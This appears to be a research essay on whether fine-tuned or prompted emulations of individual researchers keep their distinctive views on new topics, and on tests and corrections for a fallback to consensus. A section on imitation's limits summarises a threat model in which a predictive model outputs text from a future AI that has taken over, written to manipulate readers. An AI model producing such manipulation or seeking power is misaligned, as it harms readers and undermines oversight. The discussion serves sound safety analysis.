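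Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained conventional prediction programs on French appeal judges' rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. Programs trained on a single judge predicted that judge's rulings better than a general program trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by all judges. The best single-judge program scored 92.9% on a combined measure of accuracy, against 82.6% for the general program. What the programs learned about one judge did not transfer to others. All the cases concerned the same question, though, so the programs were never tested on a topic missing from the judge's record. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well they would predict the same judge's rulings on, say, a contract.

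The closest test on new questions is *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, in which Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections and 21 respondents to the American National Election Studies. They trained each Swiss model on the candidate's answers to 48 policy questions and tested it on 12 others. Training started with arguments that another model had written for both sides of each question. The candidate's model then wrote a short argument before each answer and was rewarded when the answer matched the candidate's.

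After training, the largest of the three models tested had a macro-F1 score of 70.7 on its predictions for the Swiss, compared with 50 for random answers. The same model scored 66.2 when it was given examples in a prompt instead of being trained. For the Americans, who could also answer "neutral", the score was 45.4 with training, compared with 33.3 for random answers. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to each possible answer, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

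Training on one person's answers therefore carried over to questions the model had not seen, but for two reasons it is unclear whether it would also carry over to topics the person never addressed. First, the Swiss test took one question from each of 12 policy areas and left the area's other questions in the training data, so the model had trained on questions closely related to every test question. Second, a Swiss candidate's party strongly predicts the candidate's opinions, so a model could beat random answers without learning anything about the candidate beyond the party's positions.

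The trained models were also more centrist and more conservative than the candidates they represented. The shift toward the centre could be ordinary shrinkage, but the conservative shift is a bias that remained after training on the candidates' own answers.

These models learned from survey answers rather than prose. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on one researcher's collected writing and then scored its positions on topics the writing doesn't cover.

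### What a fair experiment would need

Such a study would begin with new questions, because a famous author's published opinions may already be in the model's pretraining data. The authors would answer in private before anyone built an emulation, and again a few weeks later to show how stable each opinion was. Readers who did not know the answers would search each author's corpus and sort the questions by whether the corpus covers the topic, contains only related material, or contains neither.

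A second version could use existing writing. The researchers would remove everything an author had written on one topic, train a model on the rest and test it on the missing topic. This would be cheaper, and they could remove as little as one essay or as much as a whole subject. It would work best for authors whose writing was private or appeared after the model's pretraining ended.

Fine-tuning would have to beat several alternatives on the same questions:

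- the average answer of the author's field, and of the author's school
- the untuned model, given only the author's name and profession
- the untuned model, with the corpus available through retrieval
- a model fine-tuned in the same way on a colleague's writing

Gu and colleagues trained models on two researchers' ratings of ideas, and each model predicted the other researcher's preferences nearly as well as those of the researcher it was trained on. If an emulation of Nadia predicts her colleague's preferences equally well, it has learned about their field rather than what distinguishes her.

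The scoring would also have to separate positions from style. Judges who saw the original prose might recognise a "Dave" or a "Jerry", so the authors and emulations could give their positions as numbers, or an editor could rewrite every answer in the same neutral prose before the comparison. The emulation would answer each question many times. The main result would be the correlation between the emulation's departures from the field average and the author's real departures, reported separately for each of the three groups of questions. The rate of dissent would also be reported separately, so that a general tendency to disagree would not be mistaken for a specific opinion.

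Ten questions, as in the Dennett experiment, would be far too few. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if it were 0.2, about 194. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and each group of questions would need that many. Few researchers would answer several hundred questions twice, but ten researchers could each answer 20 on topics their writing doesn't cover. That would be enough to find out whether fine-tuning carries opinions to new topics on average, but not whether it does so for any one researcher.

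## What research loses when emulations agree with the field

Without evidence that fine-tuning carries a researcher's positions to new topics, we should expect much of an emulated Nadia's answer about licensing to come from a default. This seems to defeat the purpose of emulating unusual researchers. The underlying model can already report what most of Nadia's field thinks, so an emulation of her is worth building only for the ways she differs from the field. But people mainly want help with new problems, which her corpus doesn't cover. On those problems the emulation loses her differences and gives the field's view, so that is where it adds least to the underlying model.

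### What an emulation adds to the underlying model

Under the shrinkage formulas, if a researcher's known position has a correlation of 0.8 with her position on a new topic, using it removes 64% of the expected squared error from guessing the field mean. With a correlation of 0.3, it removes only 9%. An emulation could therefore be a good substitute for Nadia on a subject close to her papers and nearly worthless on one a little further away.

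However, the underlying model represents the field's view less accurately than the argument requires. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, the models' research proposals reached only about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited. The two researchers in Gu and colleagues' experiment also shared a taste in ideas that an ordinary model largely lacked. Emulating even a thoroughly typical researcher could therefore add the field's own judgement of ideas. But any competent member of the field could supply that judgement, so it is not a reason to emulate a rare researcher.

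An emulation would probably preserve more of a researcher's disagreements with the field on new problems that are related to the researcher's records. Digital twins recovered far more of people's distinctive opinions on policies, where the records contained related answers, than on most other questions. When a disagreement is lost, the field's view doesn't always replace it. The twins' answers varied more than their accuracy justified, so an emulated researcher may dissent where the real one does not. This could do more harm than bland agreement, because someone might spend months on an idea in the false belief that Nadia would back it.

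The argument hardly applies when people ask an emulation to predict objections to a draft, since the right objection may already be in the corpus. It applies much more strongly when they ask what to work on next or whether an untried plan is sound.

### Why twenty emulations may be worth two

Many plans for emulation involve large teams, and a shared default does more harm to a team than to a single emulation. Suppose twenty emulated researchers each estimate the chance that a safety technique will still work on a larger model. Part of the error in each estimate comes from the underlying model and is the same for all twenty. The rest is independent for each emulation. If each part has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single estimate has an error variance of 10² + 10² = 200. Averaging the twenty estimates divides the variance of the independent part by 20 but not that of the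 shared part, so the total falls only to 100 + 5 = 105. Averaging just two fully independent estimates would do slightly better, with a variance of 100.

In general, if *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, averaging *N* of them is as good as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. In the example, *r* is 100/200, or 0.5, so the twenty emulations are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

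| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 emulations | Worth of 20 | Worth of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the emulations' errors have correlation *r*, a team of them is never worth more than 1/*r* independent researchers, however many copies it contains. Human researchers share errors too, because they read the same papers and often had the same teachers, so the emulations' correlation should be compared with theirs, not with zero. Nobody appears to have measured either correlation for alignment researchers. The simulated philosophers all gave the same answer to some questions, which suggests that the correlation could be close to 1 for emulations built from little personal data.

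The formula applies only when a team pools its estimates. Twenty emulations that each run a different experiment still get through twenty experiments.

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. Suppose each emulation is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If five independent emulations all answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five repeat one default, which is itself right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3. A user usually can't tell which has happened. If the two cases were equally likely before the emulations answered, the odds are about 2.9 to 1.

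Under the same assumptions, a unanimous answer from twenty emulations is slightly weaker evidence, at about 2.3 to 1. Twenty independent emulations would hardly ever agree completely, so their agreement suggests a shared default. If that default is the field consensus, even these odds overstate what the user has learned, since the user probably already knew the field's view and had taken it into account.

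### Why a field needs people who disagree

A research field has to divide its researchers among several approaches because nobody knows in advance which will work. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do best when some members pursue an approach that all of them consider less promising.

Suppose 20 people can work on either of two approaches to a problem, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. With *n* people, the favourite has a 0.6*n*/(*n* + 5) chance of success and the outsider has a 0.3*n*/(*n* + 5) chance. If everyone works on the favourite, the field has a 48% chance of solving the problem. If six people switch to the outsider, the chance rises to 53%, because those six were adding little to the favourite's chance.

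Kitcher also argued that personal ambition can bring about roughly the right split. In the example, if one person gets the credit whenever an approach succeeds, each of the 20 people working on the favourite has a 2.4% chance of getting the credit, while the first to switch to the outsider has a 5% chance. People would keep switching until about five had left. Emulations that revert to the consensus would all join the favourite, and they have no careers to give them a reason to switch. Whoever runs them could assign six to the outsider, but only if somebody has already thought of that approach. An approach that only an unusual researcher would have thought of would go unexplored.

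Disagreement can also stop a field from giving up on a good method too early. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods. In each round, the scientists test the method they think is better, see their contacts' results, and revise their beliefs. When everyone sees every result, a run of unlucky results can turn the whole community against the better method. Nobody then tests it again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Communities whose scientists had fewer contacts took longer to agree, but they more often agreed on the better method. Strong initial convictions helped in a similar way, although scientists with both few contacts and strong convictions could go on disagreeing for too long.

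Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, and most researchers lost interest in a bacterial cause until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s.

Emulations built on one model start with the same prior and tend to read evidence in the same way, so they resemble a community in which everyone sees everyone else's results. If each of five researchers independently has a 20% chance of dropping a good approach after a setback, all five will drop it only 0.03% of the time. Five emulations that always judged alike would all drop it 20% of the time. The danger varies by field. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limiting contact between scientists helps mainly on hard problems, with few scientists, small experiments or methods that differ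 only slightly. Choosing between alignment strategies may well be that kind of problem.

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem-solvers search for the highest point in a landscape, each with a different rule for where to look next. When one gets stuck, another takes over. Under their assumptions, a large enough random group beats a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers get stuck in the same places.

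The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the result is trivial and supports no such lesson about real groups. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) takes the criticism further and answers Page's reply to her. The theorem's solvers come from a pool with many clones of each type. A large random group will almost certainly include every type, and the theorem assumes that for every dead end, some type can find a way out. The group of best solvers consists of clones of a single type, so it gets stuck wherever that type does. The 2023 paper uses counterexamples to show that the theorem can fail without some of these assumptions. It also revises the assumptions to compare ability and diversity fairly, and derives the opposite theorem, "Ability trumps diversity".

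The theorem is therefore poor support for diverse teams in general. But its use of clones, which is unrealistic for people, is reasonable for emulations. Twenty copies of the best available researcher will get stuck wherever that researcher does. Emulations of twenty different people will do better only if they keep their different ways of searching, and they may not do so on new problems.

### How far imitation can reach

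johnswentworth argues that imitating people can buy only a limited amount of progress, because a model can generalise only so far beyond the existing writing before it fails. He measures the distance in bits, each of which halves the possibilities. If a model expects people to survive the arrival of advanced AI in one future out of 32, it takes five bits to pick out a future in which they do (2⁵ = 32). If the odds are one in a million, it takes about 20.

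Generalising too well is also dangerous. An accurate model might predict that an AI will have taken over the world before 2050. A prompt for a johnswentworth post from that year would then return what such an AI would write under his name, perhaps to manipulate the reader. Developers might one day be able to edit the model's internals so that its predictions exclude a takeover. But if the chance of avoiding a takeover was one in a million to begin with, the most likely reason one didn't happen might be a nuclear war or an asteroid, and researchers wouldn't get decades of quiet work in either case. He concludes that imitation helps only if people are already fairly close to solving the problem, and that asking for research from the near future is safer.

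One commenter suggested a way to simulate years of work without the model having to predict the world years ahead. The simulated researcher would wake up on the same day again and again, with a written record of all the earlier work but no memory of it. The system could occasionally check its predictions with the real researcher.

Another commenter objected that an improbable world can still be easy to simulate. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is very unlikely, yet a model can easily simulate it. A user could specify weather that changed turnout in key districts, so that voters elected politicians who favoured very strict AI regulation. The commenter conceded that the model might give some weight to the possibility that an AI was controlling the weather. A third commenter pointed out that a powerful model's output would shape the future it was predicting, so its predictions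 could be self-fulfilling. johnswentworth answered that he had deliberately left this complication out.

The repeated day addresses the danger of takeover better than it addresses the lack of personal data. After many repetitions, the simulated researcher would be working mostly from notes the model had written, and any default in the early notes could shape everything that followed. Occasional questions to the real researcher would catch this only if they happened to cover the affected subjects.

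Even if johnswentworth is right, the limit applies to imitation, not to research by AI in general. A system that can check its own answers doesn't need to predict what anyone would write. Hall and Myers (2026) observe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is now rapidly solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics.

### When the consensus is the better answer

An emulation that misrepresents Nadia's views can still give correct answers. If she is mistaken about licensing, an answer that has drifted toward the field's view may be better advice than her own. When a question has several incompatible heterodox answers, at most one of them can be correct. If a field's average opinion is usually closer to the truth than its dissenters are, reverting to it will make an emulation's advice more accurate on average, even if the emulation is a poor likeness of the researcher.

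Losing unorthodox ideas matters more when ideas are easy to test. Suppose ten researchers each have an unorthodox idea with an independent 5% chance of working. The best prediction for any one idea is that it will fail. But someone who can try all ten has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works, and loses that chance if emulations have replaced the ideas with the consensus. There is more reason to prefer the consensus for a decision that nobody can test or reverse, such as relying on a safety technique for a dangerous model.

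A researcher's methods may also be more useful than their positions. A habit of checking for a certain kind of error, or a good sense of which experiment to run first, could help on topics the corpus never mentions. In applying such methods, though, emulations have to compete with ordinary models.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions once somebody has set the problem. It used eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. Each model chose its experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for every model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The human baseline was the best expert attempt at each task, from 24 experts in all. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score.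 Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did on average.

On this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Anyone emulating a researcher for their skill at designing experiments would have to show that the emulation beats the ordinary model it is built on.

### Automated researchers with nobody to imitate

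*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which do not emulate anyone, with experienced safety researchers. Five of these AI agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and power seeking. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and posted the result to a common forum before trying again. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

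Twenty-eight human researchers, each published on at least one of the failures, had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers and agents worked under unequal conditions, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

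In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. If a real expert's idea gave the agents no measurable advantage, an emulated expert's idea probably wouldn't have either. But these tasks return a score after every attempt, so an agent that starts in a poor direction soon finds out.

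The agents did well with very conventional ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Their scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. A language model that judged novelty rated the human ideas no more original, giving them 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods.

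Chen and colleagues then made some agents discard any method that the judge rated too familiar. The novelty of the winning methods rose to 64 and 66, and these methods matched or beat the others on the benchmarks. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents that could read each other's findings closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 17.1% for agents that could not. This differs from what Zollman's model might lead one to expect, though each figure comes from a single run.

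All of this depends on somebody having built a benchmark. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can hand AI tasks that have an easily checked numerical score, but still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why. Some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A danger that no one has recognised has no benchmark, and recognising a danger early may require a view that most of the field doesn't yet share.

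### Judging what is worth doing

Models are much worse at judging research proposals than at improving a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. For each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had rated the two at least two points apart, with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

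With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and only Fable 5 scored above chance by more than noise could easily explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so greater general ability has not solved the problem.

Models made some of their errors by giving too much weight to how closely each proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. This happened in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of these 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A reader who commented on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either the researchers or the models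 had given a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of the proposal pairs, hardly more than chance. On choices like these, an emulation may have no field consensus to fall back on. It would probably default to the underlying model's preferences, which are a poor guide to what experts think.

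Examples of researchers' preferences did not reliably help either. When Baig and colleagues put such examples in the prompt, some models improved and others got worse. The models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked. An emulation that had read Nadia's past reviews might approve any proposal that used her favourite method, including one she would reject for asking the wrong question.

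The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would have succeeded. The other experts still disagreed with the confident researcher on nearly a quarter of the pairs, and the data doesn't show in which cases that researcher was mistaken and in which they saw something the others had missed.

Hall and Myers found a similar division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. An emulation that had learned an excellent researcher's sense of which questions matter would therefore supply something ordinary models lack. It would be useful only if it could apply that sense to questions the researcher had never considered, but an emulation that had reverted to a default could sound just as sure of its choice.

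## Detecting the fallback and correcting for it

A default answer can sound as confident as a real opinion, so nobody can recognise one just by reading it. Intuition about where emulations go wrong is unreliable too. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, an earlier report on the 19 studies, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked a group of mainly scholars and managers to predict five average experimental effects, both for people and for their digital twins. The 95% confidence intervals of the predictions contained all five effects in people but only two of the five in twins. Builders therefore need tests, several of which require only extra runs of the model.

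### Tests that need no answers from the researcher

The simplest test is to ask the same question with Nadia's corpus in the prompt, with an empty persona, and with a one-line description of a typical member of her field. If the three answers are 61, 60 and 50, the corpus made almost no difference, and the emulation is probably giving the assistant's opinion. An answer of 51 from the emulation would be harder to interpret, because it might reflect either a fallback to the field consensus or real evidence that Nadia is typical on this question. An answer far from both comparisons doesn't prove that the emulation knows her view, because it could be a stereotype of her school.

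Some answers change between runs of the same prompt. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 profiles, and 29.5% of the pairs of answers to identical prompts differed. A tester should therefore run each version many times and compare the averages. If answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 25 runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

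A corpus swap keeps the question and replaces Nadia's writing with a colleague's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used a similar design to study sycophancy, comparing a model given no user profile, a matching profile, or somebody else's. If the emulation's answer stays the same after a swap, either the answer didn't depend on the corpus or the two researchers' writings happen to support the same answer.

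A changed answer shows that the corpus had an effect, but the effect may have nothing to do with Nadia's views. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed one trait of a simulated person and checked whether unrelated choices stayed the same. When they changed the person's appetite for risk, for example, models also changed their choice between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. Even when told that the person had no preference on the unrelated matter, models changed their probability of choosing an option by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced this share to at most 3.6%. Such stereotypes therefore probably affect an emulation's answers most on topics where the corpus states no preference.

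Two controls would make a swap more informative. The tester could swap in the corpus of a colleague from Nadia's own school, since a model that knows only her school should give much the same answer. The tester could also ask questions that neither corpus could help answer, such as which phone case the researcher would choose. If swapping changes those answers as often as it changes the answers about licensing, the changes on licensing mean little.

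Another test is to remove the passages most closely related to the question. Suchecki and Florès did this with survey profiles, withholding the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. For life satisfaction, these were household income, health and main activity. The removal changed 52.9% of the answers, compared with the 29.5% that differed between identical prompts. The answers also became more alike, with the most common one rising on average from 45.1% to 55.0% of the total. The model answered as firmly as before. Keeping the three attributes in the profile but marking them "not recorded" gave almost the same results.

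If removing Nadia's complaint about the ethics board changes her emulation's answer on licensing, the model was using the complaint. But it may have been wrong to treat impatience with one board as opposition to regulation. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the complaint, because it may have switched to other evidence once the complaint was gone. In an earlier experiment that withheld only the strongest attribute, the model relied on the second strongest instead on 13 of the 15 questions.

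Repeated sampling tests whether the emulation is uncertain. If Nadia's corpus leaves a question open, an ideal emulation would give varied answers, so wide variation is a useful warning. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the corpus settles the question. The variance in GPT-5-mini's answers between runs was only 12% of the variance in real people's answers around what their profiles predict. It was most consistent when asked how interested the person was in politics, giving the same answer in all three runs for 88.2% of profiles. But it also described 88.6% of all profiles as "quite interested", so its most consistent answer was a default. A tester also needs to check whether answers vary between people.

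Asking the emulation whether it knows Nadia's view can't replace these tests. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), researchers told simulated people that they had never heard of certain real items. Across 96 questions to each of two models, the simulated people never claimed to recognise the items, but their ratings still reflected what the models knew about them. The models in Ren and colleagues' experiments likewise reported no preference about colour while their choices shifted.

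### Reassigning predictions to other people

A firmer test requires real answers from several people. Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's twin predictions from the mega-study to another participant in it, then recalculated the de-meaned R-squared. Reassignment breaks only the link between each prediction and its person, so a model that produced realistic variety without capturing anything specific to individuals would score about the same before and after.

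Across 10,000 random reassignments, the twins' score fell from 4.44% to an average of 0.002%, with a maximum of 0.036%. The twins therefore contained real information about individuals, but very little.

Emulations can pass this test using only information about each person's group. Suppose ten researchers belong to two schools, and each emulation gives its school's average answer. Shuffling the predictions among all ten would lower the score, because some researchers would receive the other school's answer. Shuffling them within each school would leave the score unchanged, which would show that the predictions reflect only the school and not the individual.

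The test also needs enough people. There are only 120 ways to assign five sets of predictions to five researchers, so the correct assignment has a 1 in 120 chance of scoring best by luck. Scoring best is therefore respectable evidence about the five emulations as a group, but Nadia's could still be the worst of them.

### Making abstention the default

A developer can try to make a model's fallback a refusal to answer. Kang and colleagues did this with networks that classify images. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, rather than to name the category, and it then took the action with the highest predicted reward. A correct category earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0.

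One dataset had ten equally common categories. Always choosing the same category would be right a tenth of the time, for an average reward of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

As the images became noisier, the network's predictions moved toward these averages, as networks' predictions often do on unfamiliar inputs. It predicted a reward of about −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier kept choosing categories because abstaining was never the correct label in its training. Across four datasets, the two kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues note that better methods of abstaining probably exist, and say they do not fully understand when networks revert this way.

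An emulation trained with the same rewards would learn to abstain on controversial questions when it has no information about Nadia's view, but it would still repeat the consensus on settled ones, where her dissent would be most unusual. Answering has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 80%, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If 90% of her field supports some policy, the emulation should therefore answer that she supports it too.

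A better reward would credit the emulation only for improving on the field average. The builder could subtract the emulation's squared error from the squared error of guessing that average, then subtract a fixed penalty for answering. Suppose the field's views have an SD of 20, so guessing the average has an expected squared error of 400. If a known view of Nadia's correlates 0.8 with her view on a topic her corpus doesn't cover, a good prediction reduces that error by 0.8² × 400, or 256. If the correlation is 0.3, the reduction is only 36. With a penalty of 100, the emulation should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. To train it this way, the builder would need researchers' real answers on topics missing from their corpora.

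Abstaining discards weak evidence that might have been useful, and it leaves the user without an answer on the new problems that people want emulated researchers for.

### Stretching the predictions

Other corrections try to restore the differences between people that shrinkage removes. Constrained Bayes, which the statistician Thomas Louis proposed in the 1980s, looks for the most accurate set of estimates that also has the right overall spread. In the simplest case, it multiplies every predicted deviation from the average by

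√(1 + leftover variance / variance of the predictions).

For a calibrated predictor, this equals 1 divided by the correlation between predictions and real answers.

In the following invented example, the builder knows four researchers' views on whether everyone should publish their research code, and must predict their views on licensing. Both sets of views have an average of 50 and the same spread, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The multiplier is therefore 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

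| Researcher | View on publishing code | Shrunken prediction on licensing | Stretched prediction | Real view on licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 10 | 38 | 10 | 70 |
| Lena | 30 | 44 | 30 | 10 |
| Nadia | 70 | 56 | 70 | 30 |
| Tom | 90 | 62 | 90 | 90 |

The stretched predictions have exactly the right spread, with an SD of 31.6 instead of 9.5. But their correlation with the real views is still 0.3, because multiplying every deviation by the same number adds no information. The average squared error rises from 910 to 1,400, compared with 1,000 for guessing 50 every time. Here, stretching amounts to assuming that people's views on licensing are exactly as strong as their views on code. The resulting prediction happens to be right for Tom, but for Omar, who supports licensing, it is fierce opposition.

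This can still be useful to someone who wants to know how many researchers hold extreme views but not which ones. Drawing a random plausible answer for each person would also restore the spread on average, but with an expected squared error of 1,820.

Stretching the answers of the mega-study's twins would increase their error, because the answers already varied more than their accuracy justified. Minimising the error would require multiplying their deviations by about 0.38 (their correlation of 0.24 divided by their relative spread of 0.63), which would shrink them further. It therefore makes sense to check that an emulation has shrunk its answers too much before stretching them.

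Stretching also leaves the average unchanged, even if it is wrong. Real answers from some participants can help correct it. Wang and colleagues simulated another team's study of how Democrats and Republicans rate both parties, and used human answers to calibrate the simulations. The deviation from the original study's results fell from 23.68 to 7.37 for GPT-5.4, but only from 36.95 to 32.48 for Llama 4 Scout.

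### Amplifying the persona

Builders can do something similar inside the language model while it writes. Before choosing each word, a model gives every candidate a score. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, calculated these scores twice, once with a prompt describing the desired persona and once with the default assistant prompt, then exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = persona score + *α* × (persona score − default score)

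When *α* is zero, the model follows the persona prompt as usual. A larger *α* favours words that the persona prompt made more likely.

This can overcome a default that persists despite instructions. Qwen 2.5 14B, told to play a student who struggles with maths, still got 91% of the problems right. With *α* at 2, it got 11% right. But lower accuracy always scored better on this test, so the result doesn't show whether the model played a realistic struggling student or a caricature of one. When the same model played a good student, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 75.5%.

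Amplification had side effects in other tests too. In one, Dong and colleagues told models to answer questions in a single field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. When *α* was 2, the share of questions within the field that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 99% to 44%. This contradicts the researchers' claim that amplification didn't reduce the models' willingness to answer such questions.

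Suppose the default prompt gives a 60% chance of supporting licensing, and adding Nadia's corpus raises this to 70% because it reveals her school. The odds of support rise from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.56. Amplification multiplies the odds by that factor again for each unit of *α*:

| *α* | Chance of supporting licensing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 96% |

Nadia actually leans against licensing. Amplification has taken a mild stereotype and turned it into a firm conviction, without any new evidence about her.

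The result depends largely on what the builder subtracts. *Context Steering* (He and Pandey, 2024) compares a model with and without personal context, and can strengthen or weaken that context's influence. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned on one user with the original model. Both comparisons keep whatever the person shares with their group. *FleetPilot* (2026) prepares its adjustment by comparing relevant parts of a user's history with passages from other people's histories, which should remove more of what users have in common.

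For Nadia, the natural comparison is a colleague from the same school. If the emulation gives a 70% chance of supporting licensing with either person's corpus, the difference is zero and amplifying it changes nothing. This avoids exaggerating the stereotype, but the emulation's answer is still wrong.

### Asking the researcher

An emulation can refer difficult questions to the researcher while they are alive and willing to answer. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 88 paid survey respondents. Each person answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys on subjects such as immigration, crime and health. GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 further questions from the same sources. The system filled in the predicted answer if GPT-4o gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise asked the person. Participants later answered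 the automatically completed questions themselves so that the team could check the predictions.

The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and handed back the rest. On a seven-point scale, their predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points on the questions they answered and 1.22 points on all questions. This implies an average error of about 1.48 points on the questions they handed back, so the model's confidence helped identify its weaker predictions.

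It is less clear that the model was confident because of its data on the person. If 80% of people choose the same answer to a question, a model could be 80% confident in that answer for everybody. The system would then answer the question instead of handing it back, even for people who disagree with the majority. It would help to know how well the average participant's answer would have predicted each person's. The test questions also covered the same six subjects as the earlier surveys, so the system may need to hand back more than half of the questions on topics a researcher hasn't discussed.

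An emulation of Nadia should therefore use her corpus as well as the model's confidence to decide when to refer a question to her. The system could ask her whenever the corpus contains no direct statement on the question and the model's answer is about the same as the one it would give for a typical colleague. She would get some questions on which she agrees with the field, but the system would also catch cases where she disagrees and the model is confident in the consensus answer.

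Her time then limits how many copies can work at once. If 20 copies each face ten questions of judgement a day and refer 49% of them to her, she gets about 98 questions. At five minutes each, they take her about eight hours. The system can add her answers to the corpus so that no copy asks the same question again, but new research will keep raising questions she hasn't answered.

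## Interviewing a researcher before emulating them

If an emulation would otherwise refer a hundred questions a day to Nadia, its builder could save her time by asking her some of them in advance. An interview also adds information about her, unlike stretching or amplifying the emulation's predictions. But she can answer only so many questions, so the builder needs to know how much an interview is likely to help and what to ask.

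### What a two-hour interview adds

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a team led from Stanford University had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each in the summer of 2024. Participants said about 6,500 words on average. The interview script, adapted from the American Voices project, covered their life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

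The team gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person. They divided the model's accuracy on the GSS by participants' own accuracy on the two-week retest. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 0.86 | 0.92 |

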